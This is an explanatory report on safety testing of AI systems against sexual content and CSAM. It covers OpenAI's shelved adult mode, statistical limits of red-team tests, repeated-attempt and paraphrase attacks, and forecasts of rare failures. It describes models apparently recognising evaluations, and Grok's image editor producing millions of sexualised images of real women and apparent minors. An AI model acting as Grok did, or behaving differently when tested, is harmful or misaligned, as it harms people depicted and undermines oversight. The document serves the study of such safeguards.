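OpenAI faced a different decision because it planned to allow sexual content. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would permit erotica for verified adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

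An adult mode changes what a test has to measure. Testers can count any erotic reply from the ordinary version of ChatGPT as a failure, but in an adult mode the same reply to the same prompt may be acceptable for a 30-year-old and seriously harmful for a 13-year-old. Recognising sexual content isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so much of the protection depends on the age check.

Even a fairly accurate age check could let many children into a chatbot's adult mode. If two million children use the chatbot and the check mistakes 5% of them for adults, 100,000 children could use that mode. The company could make the check stricter, as OpenAI did with its photo classifier, but it would wrongly exclude more adults or require them to show identification.

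Test results may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve ChatGPT's adult mode. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) says that the age-verification systems had unacceptable error rates. The evidence is thin, however, and other coverage puts more weight on objections from people inside and around the company.

Besides the objections about age checks, employees, advisers and investors raised concerns about moderation and emotional attachment to AI, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). One adviser warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The Financial Times, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, also mentioned the risk of exposing minors to sexual content.

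Ordinary abuse testing is a poor way to study emotional attachment. A tester can learn within minutes whether a chatbot will write an explicit scene, but a user may take weeks or months to become dependent on it. A paid tester who knows the conversation is an exercise may never become attached. To measure this harm, a company would have to follow willing adult users over time and compare them with people who used the ordinary version of the chatbot.

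OpenAI seems to have accepted at least part of this argument. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. That is a sensible reason to delay, because the research could change the decision.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons. TechSpot reports that the company said it was refocusing on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its Sora video app that month. Tech Newsday links the change to competition from Anthropic and Google. So it's hard to know whether the advisers' warnings would have been enough if the adult mode had been central to OpenAI's business. Meta launched its companions even though its safety staff had also raised serious objections.

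OpenAI has not permanently ruled out an adult mode. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

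## What a passed test says about millions of users, and what a gradual release adds

Suppose the photo-editing app from the earlier examples meets its launch limits, producing no explicit pictures of recognisable people in 3,000 test attempts. After release, users make 100,000 attempts of the same kind every day. The test result is good, but many of those attempts could still succeed.

### The most a clean test can prove

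If the app fails on a share *p* of abusive requests, each request has a 1 − *p* chance of producing no failure. The chance that *n* separate requests all produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so even a flawed app will sometimes get a clean result. To find out how flawed it could be, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

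The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. If the failure rate were above the limit, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For the app's 3,000 clean attempts, the limit is 3/3,000, the 0.1% mentioned earlier. At 100,000 attempts a day, the app could still produce up to 100 explicit fake pictures a day.

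This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But to be equally confident of fewer than one such picture a day, the company would need 300,000 attempts that produced none. Drug companies use the same rule when a side effect doesn't appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and some side effects are discovered only after a drug is on sale.

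The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict the result of another. Test prompts rarely meet this condition, because testers and programs write many versions of the same idea. If a filter blocks one version, it will probably block the others too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, gives a standard correction:

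**effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here *m* is the number of versions of each idea and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the 3,000 attempts consist of 120 ideas with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, they count as only about 880 independent attempts, and the limit rises from 100 fake pictures a day to about 340. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but counting all 3,000 attempts as independent certainly makes the limit too low. Similarly, an expert who makes 100 attempts, adapting each to the last, has run only one trial.

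The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate after launch unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use. When Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and a good abuse test should look different from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare such tests with.

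### What happens when users try again

A user whose request fails can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a user who tries 20 times has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). For the same reason, testers repeat a prompt to find rare failures.

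This formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and it can exaggerate the risk if the company uses an average failure rate. Some requests may succeed often and others never, and repeating one that never succeeds adds no risk. All three hypothetical products below have a 2% failure rate on a single attempt.

| How the product fails | Requests that succeed within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance each time | 33% |
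| One request in 10 has a 20% chance each time, and the rest never succeed | 10% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, and the rest never do | 2% |

A company can't tell these products apart if it tries each prompt once. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by estimating how the chance of success varies between requests. From 100 attempts at each request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with less than a sixth of the error of a simpler method. They also found that an attack method that succeeded less often on the first attempt could overtake another after about 15 attempts, so trying each prompt once can rank risks in the wrong order.

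Real models fall between the extremes in the table. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small language models without trying to get round their safety training. The requests covered general harms. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. If every request had carried the same 1% or 1.6% risk on each attempt, practically all of them would have received a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts, so some requests must have carried a much lower risk than others.

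Few people will ask 10,000 times by hand, but a program can. The company can also limit repeated attempts. If the photo app suspended an account after five blocked requests, a user with a constant 2% chance per attempt would have less than a 10% chance of success instead of 33%. The suspension would help less if the user could open another account, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says some banned users try this.

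### Why real use is harder than the test

A user who gets a refusal often rewords the request, and this can change the result even if the user has no particular skill. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, and the chance of a harmful answer sometimes varied by several orders of magnitude between paraphrases. A company that tested only one wording might have found almost no risk in a request that was quite dangerous when worded differently.

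Users also share what works. Suppose nobody at the photo company thought of a wording that succeeds half the time. One user posts it in a group, and 10,000 people try it that evening. They make about 5,000 forbidden pictures, although the company had calculated that there would be at most 100 a day. The calculation was correct for the requests in the test, but the group all copied a request that wasn't in it. The Telegram group that discussed how to make pornographic pictures of celebrities with Microsoft's generator is a real example of this kind of sharing.

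Users' requests also change over time. A celebrity scandal or a craze at a school can multiply a kind of request that was rare when testers chose their prompts, and users can find new uses that the testers didn't include. OpenAI reports that some ChatGPT users uploaded CSAM and asked the model to describe it in detail, and that others included such images in sexual roleplay. It describes these as new patterns it found by observing real use. A test of whether ChatGPT would create abusive pictures would have missed both.

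A chatbot may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers asked a model to judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from real use or from evaluations. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. These evaluations covered areas such as coding, mathematics and deception, so the result may not carry over to abuse testing, but it is still a reason to write test prompts that look like real messages.

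### Forecasting the worst request in 100,000

The 3/*n* limit uses only whether each test passed or failed. Researchers can learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful response, even if it hadn't yet produced one. The study then examined how the highest of these probabilities rose with the number of prompts.

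The growth tends to follow a regular pattern. If *p(n)* is the chance of success for the most dangerous prompt in *n*, then for large *n*:

**−log p(n) ≈ A × n⁻ᵇ**

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 attempts (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk from −4 to −3, or to three quarters of its size. If it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has an exponent of −2.25, or a 0.6% chance of success, and the worst in 100,000 has an exponent of about −1.7, or a 2% chance. A company could make this forecast after testing only 1,000 prompts.

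Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time.

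An error of a factor of ten is large for a launch decision. If the forecast is 2%, the true chance could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 20%. Someone who tries 20 times would have a 4% chance of success at the low end and would almost certainly succeed at the high end. The forecast is more useful as a warning that a test with no failures has missed a serious weakness than as an estimate of how many people will be harmed. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study users who adapt, and they didn't test sexual content or image generators.

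Angell and colleagues later reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 compared with simple repetition. They altered a model so that it misbehaved more often, collected its harmful responses, and then corrected for how much more likely the alteration had made each one. A developer could use the same method for adult sexual content, but using it to test for CSAM images would mean deliberately making illegal pictures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to train the model so that the method of Jones and colleagues forecasts its rare failures more accurately.

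These forecasts don't transfer easily between products. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts. A company that changes either should make a new forecast.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach and reported results for sexual content. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. They had a new model write the next reply and used an automated grader to check it for forbidden content. The share of replies containing such content was their forecast of the model's rate after launch.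 Once the model launched, they ran the same grader on real conversations with it to check the forecast.

The table gives the forecast and actual rates of forbidden content per 100,000 replies.

| Model | Sexual content, forecast | Sexual content, actual | Sexual content involving minors, forecast | Sexual content involving minors, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
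| GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 88.7 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

All six forecasts were within a factor of about 2.4 of the actual rate, which is good for events this rare. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecast after its release but before looking at the real results.

The method was less reliable at predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last one. It got the direction right all three times for sexual content involving minors and wrong all three times for other sexual content. Only the mistake about GPT-5.2 was serious, because the simulation predicted a fall and the actual rate rose by two thirds. Of the 13 large changes across all kinds of forbidden content, this was the only one whose direction the simulation got wrong.

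OpenAI's usual test, made up of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, also predicted a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2, but it got the direction right for only 7 of the 13 large changes. It can also mislead about how much a model has improved. On the difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, the failure rate fell almost tenfold, from 8.7% for GPT-5.1 to 0.9% for GPT-5.2. In real use, it fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000 replies. Those rates come from roughly 19 and 14 bad replies, so the small fall could be chance, but a tenfold fall would have left only about two bad replies.

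This is some of the best public evidence on how well a test result predicts real use. It suggests that a company shouldn't assume that a large improvement on a test means an equally large reduction in harm.

The replay method also has limits. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover uploaded photographs. They also excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which some people who want to hide abuse may prefer. The grader didn't rate severity. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. A completely new feature, such as a company's first photo editor, has no old conversations to replay.

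A university or regulator could also use the method to make a rough forecast for a chatbot without access to the company's records. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error across all kinds of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### What small tests catch best

Small tests are still useful because the most common failures are also the easiest to find. But the 3/*n* limit means that passing one cannot show that a product has no risk.

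| Share of abusive requests that succeed | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures a day at 100,000 abusive requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |

One tester could find the failures in the first two rows in an afternoon. If a product fails as often as the unreleased Meta chatbot did on child sexual exploitation, three prompts of that kind have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. A company that launches such a product can't attribute the failures to the limits of small-sample testing.

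Small tests are also well suited to assessing the risk from the casual abusers described earlier. A student who tries five times to undress a classmate's photograph has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt works 10% of the time, but only a 0.5% chance if each works 0.1% of the time. Cutting the safeguards' failure rate from 10% to 0.1% would stop nearly all such students, though it might only delay someone with a lot of time and a program that repeats the attempts.

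Skilled testers can learn more from a small number of trials than a fixed list of prompts can reveal. In Kaur's example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe products and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a product, the odds that it is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. But the company has to know how often its team succeeds, which it can learn by giving the team a product with a known weakness. Kaur found that developers often build models with known weaknesses but almost never report the results.

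However large a test is, it can find a failure only if it includes the kind of request that triggers it. Five requests to undress someone can reveal that a photo editor complies half the time, which 5,000 prompts about violence would miss. Foreseeability matters so much because a company that knows what people are likely to attempt can find the worst failures with few prompts.

### Opening the product a little at a time

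A company can deal with the remaining risk through gradual release, starting with few users or few features and widening access as it observes and fixes real misuse. OpenAI did this with the first version of Sora, its video generator, which it opened to a wider group of users on 9 December 2024. In a letter to two US senators that month, Park (2024), OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, wrote that only a subset of users could upload pictures or videos of people. In this trial, OpenAI banned uploads that showed minors and filtered other uploads especially strictly. It also had red teamers try specifically to make sexual deepfakes.

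Restricting this feature was sensible because a user generally needs a picture of a private person to make a convincing fake of her. Most users could still make videos from text, so OpenAI gave up only part of the product's value. Park wrote that OpenAI would monitor how people used the feature and adjust its approach. The letter includes no results from the red team or the trial, so it doesn't show how much abuse the limits prevented.

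Suppose the photo app fails on 0.1% of abusive requests and would receive 100,000 of them a day at full release. It would produce 100 forbidden pictures a day, or one a day if the company opened it to 1% of users. In both cases, the expected number of forbidden pictures must reach three before there is a 95% chance that the company has at least one to notice, for the same reason that 3 appears in the 3/*n* rule. If its monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the expected number must reach 30 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

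So a gradual release mainly limits the harm done after the company first notices a problem. It doesn't greatly reduce the number of people harmed before then. If the company needs a week to understand and fix the failure, the full release produces another 700 forbidden pictures in that time, compared with seven for the small one.

A gradual release works only if the early users resemble the later ones. If a company opens its app first to professional photographers, it may see almost no attempts at nudification and wrongly conclude that the safeguards work. It should count the abusive attempts it has observed, not just users or weeks. It also has to watch for new problems each time it widens access.

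Gradual release also has an ethical limit. Early users may agree to try an unfinished product, but the woman whose photograph one of them uploads has not agreed to take part. It is reasonable to use a gradual release to look for rare failures that careful testing missed. But testers need only a few prompts and consenting subjects to find out whether a photo editor will undress people, so it isn't reasonable to use a gradual release for that.

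### Monitoring, reports and retesting

Gradual release depends on other measures to reveal what has gone wrong, and they work at different speeds.

| Measure | What it catches | When it works | Who may be harmed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Known abuse images, recognisable requests and suspicious patterns in an account | Before the output appears, or during a later review | Nobody, if it blocks the output; otherwise the person depicted or the child using a chatbot |
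| Outside reports | Failures that the company's own systems missed | After somebody finds the content or conversation | The victim, often after others have seen the content |
| Retesting | Old failures that return, and new methods seen in real use | Before the next update or feature | People harmed before the company learned of the method |

OpenAI's monitoring compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and uses a classifier from Thorn to look for new ones. Other classifiers examine prompts and their context, and staff review only material that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI bans accounts that upload or request CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse. This monitoring is especially important because companies generally can't test directly for CSAM, so offenders may be the first to try some requests.

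But if a company uses the same classifier to block outputs and to look for failures afterwards, it will miss the same cases twice. Staff could partly correct this by reviewing a random sample of unflagged image requests, although they would see innocent users' private material.

OpenAI's published reports give some idea of how much attempted abuse a popular product attracts. The 2024 figures come from Park's letter, the 2025 figures from OpenAI's half-yearly child-safety report, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

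| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose about 79-fold in the first year and another 69% in the second. By 2026 OpenAI was making about 700 a day. Anyone who releases a general-purpose AI product to hundreds of millions of people should expect some of them to try to use it for child abuse.

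These figures don't show how often the safeguards failed, because OpenAI reports an upload of a known abuse image even when ChatGPT refuses to discuss it. One user or image can lead to several reports, and OpenAI also counts follow-up reports that add information about serious cases. The rise could reflect more users, more features, better detection or more abuse. The average number of pieces of content per report fell from 3.4 to about one between 2024 and 2025, so the kinds of cases or how they were reported probably changed too.

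Even the recipients of reports often can't tell how AI was used. NCMEC's *The work never stops* counts more than 133,000 reports in 2025 that had some connection to generative AI but too little information to show how anyone had used it. Safeguards would be easier to judge if companies published the estimated number of abusive attempts, how many produced forbidden content and how long it took to detect them.

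Outside reports can reveal failures that classifiers missed. OpenAI introduced a public form for reporting content when it launched the first Sora, and said it was working to build reporting into its products. A form helps a victim who knows that a fake exists and which company's product made it, but many victims won't know either. Reports from schools, charities and researchers can help the company find weaknesses sooner, if someone with the authority to act reads them.

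Companies can then turn what they learn from monitoring and reports into new tests. Retesting is particularly important when a company adds a feature, even if the product passed earlier tests, because those tests couldn't cover requests that only the new feature makes possible. Grok's image-editing button, discussed in the next section, was one such feature.

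## Grok's image editing: a launch with a weak prior assessment

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which many people use through X, the social network he also controls. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit one another's pictures with Grok. Over the next two weeks, Grok posted millions of sexualised images on X, many of them altered photographs of real women. The fullest official account is *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), in which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports the findings of its investigation into xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X.

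### From text prompts to an edit button

People could use Grok through a chatbot inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a conversation on X. That account replied in public, so if someone asked it to alter a woman's photograph, anyone who could read the conversation could see the result, possibly including her. Pictures made in the other two ways stayed private unless the user shared them.

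The dates below come from the Commissioner's findings, except 31 December, which comes from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | @Grok starts making images from text prompts |
| About April 2025 | @Grok starts editing existing images |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, replaces the older Aurora and keeps faces closer to the original photograph |
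| 23–24 December 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other users' pictures |
| 28 December 2025 | The companies learn of the sexual images and start to investigate |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks sexualised images of identifiable people on @Grok and limits the account's image tools to paying users |
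| 14 January 2026 | xAI extends the block to the chatbot inside X and to the separate app and website |

An older feature may have caused more of the harm than the button, which attracted much of the blame. The button took users to Grok's website, but the images that Conger and colleagues counted came from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures since the spring. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it, about 14 times as many.

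The button probably still contributed, because it showed a huge number of people that Grok could edit any picture they came across. But testing only the button would have been too late. Grok had already been able to alter strangers' photographs in public for eight months, and since July the faces in its edits had looked more like the real people. xAI had reason to test again after each of those changes.

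### What the companies assessed beforehand

Both companies had carried out privacy impact assessments, but these were written reviews of how a product uses personal information and what harm could follow, not adversarial tests.

X's assessment covered Aurora, the model from December 2024. X did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, two months after the scandal. In the update, X wrote that the incident showed its response protocol was effective, but the Commissioner did not accept this claim.

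xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It explained that the account processed no new data and only gave people another way to reach existing services. That is a reasonable answer if the question is what data the system handles. For abuse it misses the point, because a fake picture posted under a woman's photograph does her a different kind of harm from one that stays on somebody's phone.

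xAI did foresee the basic problem. It wrote that someone could use Grok to make realistic pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its existing safeguards, it relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, so that abusers would need accounts that it could ban. This could hardly have helped with @Grok, since people need an X account to post a request to it. xAI also didn't consider that large numbers of users might make such images at once. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given the safeguards it had.

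That rating depended on the safeguards working, and a written assessment can't establish that they do. xAI said the safeguards included filters on requests and outputs, including some for keywords such as "child", and lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Fingerprints can't identify a picture Grok has just made, and a filter for words about children won't stop a request about an adult.

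The companies have said little in public about whether anyone tested these safeguards by trying to get past them. X told the Commissioner that it had done a "security assessment" when it built Grok into its platform, but the findings don't indicate whether this included attempts to make sexual images. xAI was also looking into expanding its "pre-release evaluations", which implies it already did some.

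New Mexico's attorney general, who sued the companies and Musk on 1 December 2026, alleges that testers and others repeatedly warned them that Grok was prone to producing CSAM and NCII. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state's announcement doesn't date the warnings. If some of them came before the December launch, the company didn't act on a failure that somebody had found in time, which would be worse for xAI than having run no test.

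Outsiders had already wondered whether xAI was leaving enough time for testing. In August 2025, Mashable (2025) quoted the deepfake expert Henry Ajder, who said that red teaming takes time and that xAI seemed to release tools faster than other labs. He was judging from the pace of releases, without knowledge of xAI's tests.

### The warnings and the safety team

The best evidence about what happened inside the companies comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people also said the safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

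xAI's own AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. A few senior leaders shared responsibility for preventing widespread harm, and three of them announced their departures in early December, weeks before the button appeared. Some of the sources were anonymous, and neither Musk nor the companies answered the Post's detailed questions.

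Two or three people are far too few to build safeguards for an image editor on a social network, especially since the team also had to handle risks such as cyberweapons. But understaffing doesn't explain a failure to notice the problem. One worker on Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

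That is one person's impression, not a measured violation rate. But if it is roughly right, Grok had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing five such requests in a row. Even if the true rate was half the worker's estimate, five requests would have had a 95% chance of exposing the failure.

In June 2025, a post on X about Grok undressing women in photographs got more than 27 million views. In August, 15 consumer and child-safety groups asked US authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, which had a "Spicy" mode that produced nudity. Their request, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), cited a journalist who got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used the tool, without asking for nudity.

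The groups had found on 11 August that Spicy mode was not available for uploaded photographs. They warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". The December images came mainly from ordinary editing requests, not Spicy mode, but the groups had correctly predicted the kind of misuse, the victims and the scale four months in advance. Their letter also shows that xAI had already chosen to treat real photographs more strictly in one part of the product.

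### Counting the images

Three groups estimated the scale from samples of Grok's public images. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to find sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample and scaled up the result. The nonprofit AI Forensics, in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), measured how many of the people in Grok's images wore very little.

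| | Images examined | Period of the sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or at least 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million over 11 days |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | About half; no total |

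The first two estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH included men and children and covered two more days, while the Times used a deliberately conservative count. Neither includes pictures that people made privately in the app or on the website.

CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so sampling error has almost no effect on the 3 million estimate. The estimate depends much more on CCDH's definition of a sexualised image, which included anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users, including Musk, made images of themselves in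 bikinis.

The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of NCII, but the amount of NCII was still very large. If only one image in ten showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it, Grok would have posted 300,000 such images in 11 days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

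The figure for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics reported a higher share, with about 400 of its 20,000 images (2%) showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but its count covered images that were not necessarily sexual and included people who appeared to be 18, who would be adults.

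The Commissioner cited several of these estimates but endorsed none of the totals. He concluded only that CSAM and NCII were present on the companies' platforms, which they did not deny. The companies' own figures didn't establish a total either. X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images from its separate app and website, which would also make it hard for xAI to tell whether a fix had worked.

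### Eleven days to the first block

X says it started its crisis protocol on 28 December. The companies searched for forbidden content and acted against some accounts, but xAI didn't block the requests on @Grok until 8 January. All the images in the Times estimate date from 31 December or later, so Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women after the companies knew about the problem. They could have prevented most of these by switching off @Grok's image editing for two weeks, even without a working filter.

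During this period many people read an apology from @Grok for a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) explains that Grok generated the apology because a user asked for one, and that xAI itself had publicly acknowledged nothing by 2 January.

The companies also had a commercial reason to keep the feature running. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. A manager who wanted to switch the feature off would have had to argue for risking the company's best growth in months, though this doesn't prove that anyone delayed the repair on purpose.

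### Did the repairs work?

In March 2026, X told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X hadn't given the original total, so nobody could tell how many sexualised deepfakes Grok was still making. Users could still make and share them on X. xAI supplied no figures for the separate app and website. The Commissioner also thought that more than ten days was too long to wait for technical blocks.

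The claimed fall in violations could also come from fewer abusive requests rather than better safeguards. Suppose @Grok gets 100,000 abusive requests a day and fulfils 60% of them, producing 60,000 forbidden images. The company then restricts the tool to paying users, and abusive requests fall to 50,000. If Grok still fulfils 60%, it produces 30,000 forbidden images, half as many as before, although the safeguards have not improved. X could have settled this by giving the number of abusive requests and the share that succeeded, before and after the change.

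AI Forensics has better evidence that the blocks had an effect. By 13–14 January, the share of @Grok's sampled images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. The paywall would have reduced the number of images, but not necessarily this share. Users may also have asked for fewer such pictures once the scandal broke, so the blocks may not explain the whole drop. The attorneys general of several US states also accepted that the measures appeared to have reduced the volume of such images, but wanted proof that the measures would last, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General.

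The fixes were much weaker outside @Grok. AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce far more explicit material than X, including full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the new limits didn't cover the app or website, although xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended its block to them on 14 January. The Post found that after the companies announced restrictions, which applied only where such pictures were illegal, Americans could still use the app to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok also still undressed men, according to tests by The Verge described in Knobloch's *Media report*.

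xAI later told the Commissioner that it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and of pictures of minors. It had also stopped people without a subscription from using the Imagine section of the separate app and website. In June, however, a WIRED investigation found that Grok's platform still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hosting an image is different from generating one, and some of the pictures could have been months old. But the company should have been looking for old pictures as well, because a victim is no better off if the fake on the site dates from January.

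### What the Commissioner asked for

The Commissioner found that both companies had broken Canada's privacy law. They hadn't obtained valid consent from the people in the pictures, and a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to use personal information to make sexualised deepfakes. The companies argued that the users who wrote the requests were responsible. He replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

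He made five recommendations in June 2026.

| Recommendation | Timing | Companies' response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine until the companies can show that its safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Develop a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in image tools and other new products | Within six months | Accepted, though they said they already had one |
| Have an independent auditor check the safeguards on all three versions of Grok, with statistics | Every year until the problem is resolved | Accepted |
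| Show that they regularly look for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Within six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on user warnings, audits and pre-release evaluations | Within three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with evidence of how well the safeguards work. The Commissioner considered the case unresolved because the companies had not yet supplied that evidence. He couldn't force them to suspend the tool because current Canadian law gives him no power to issue orders, according to *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

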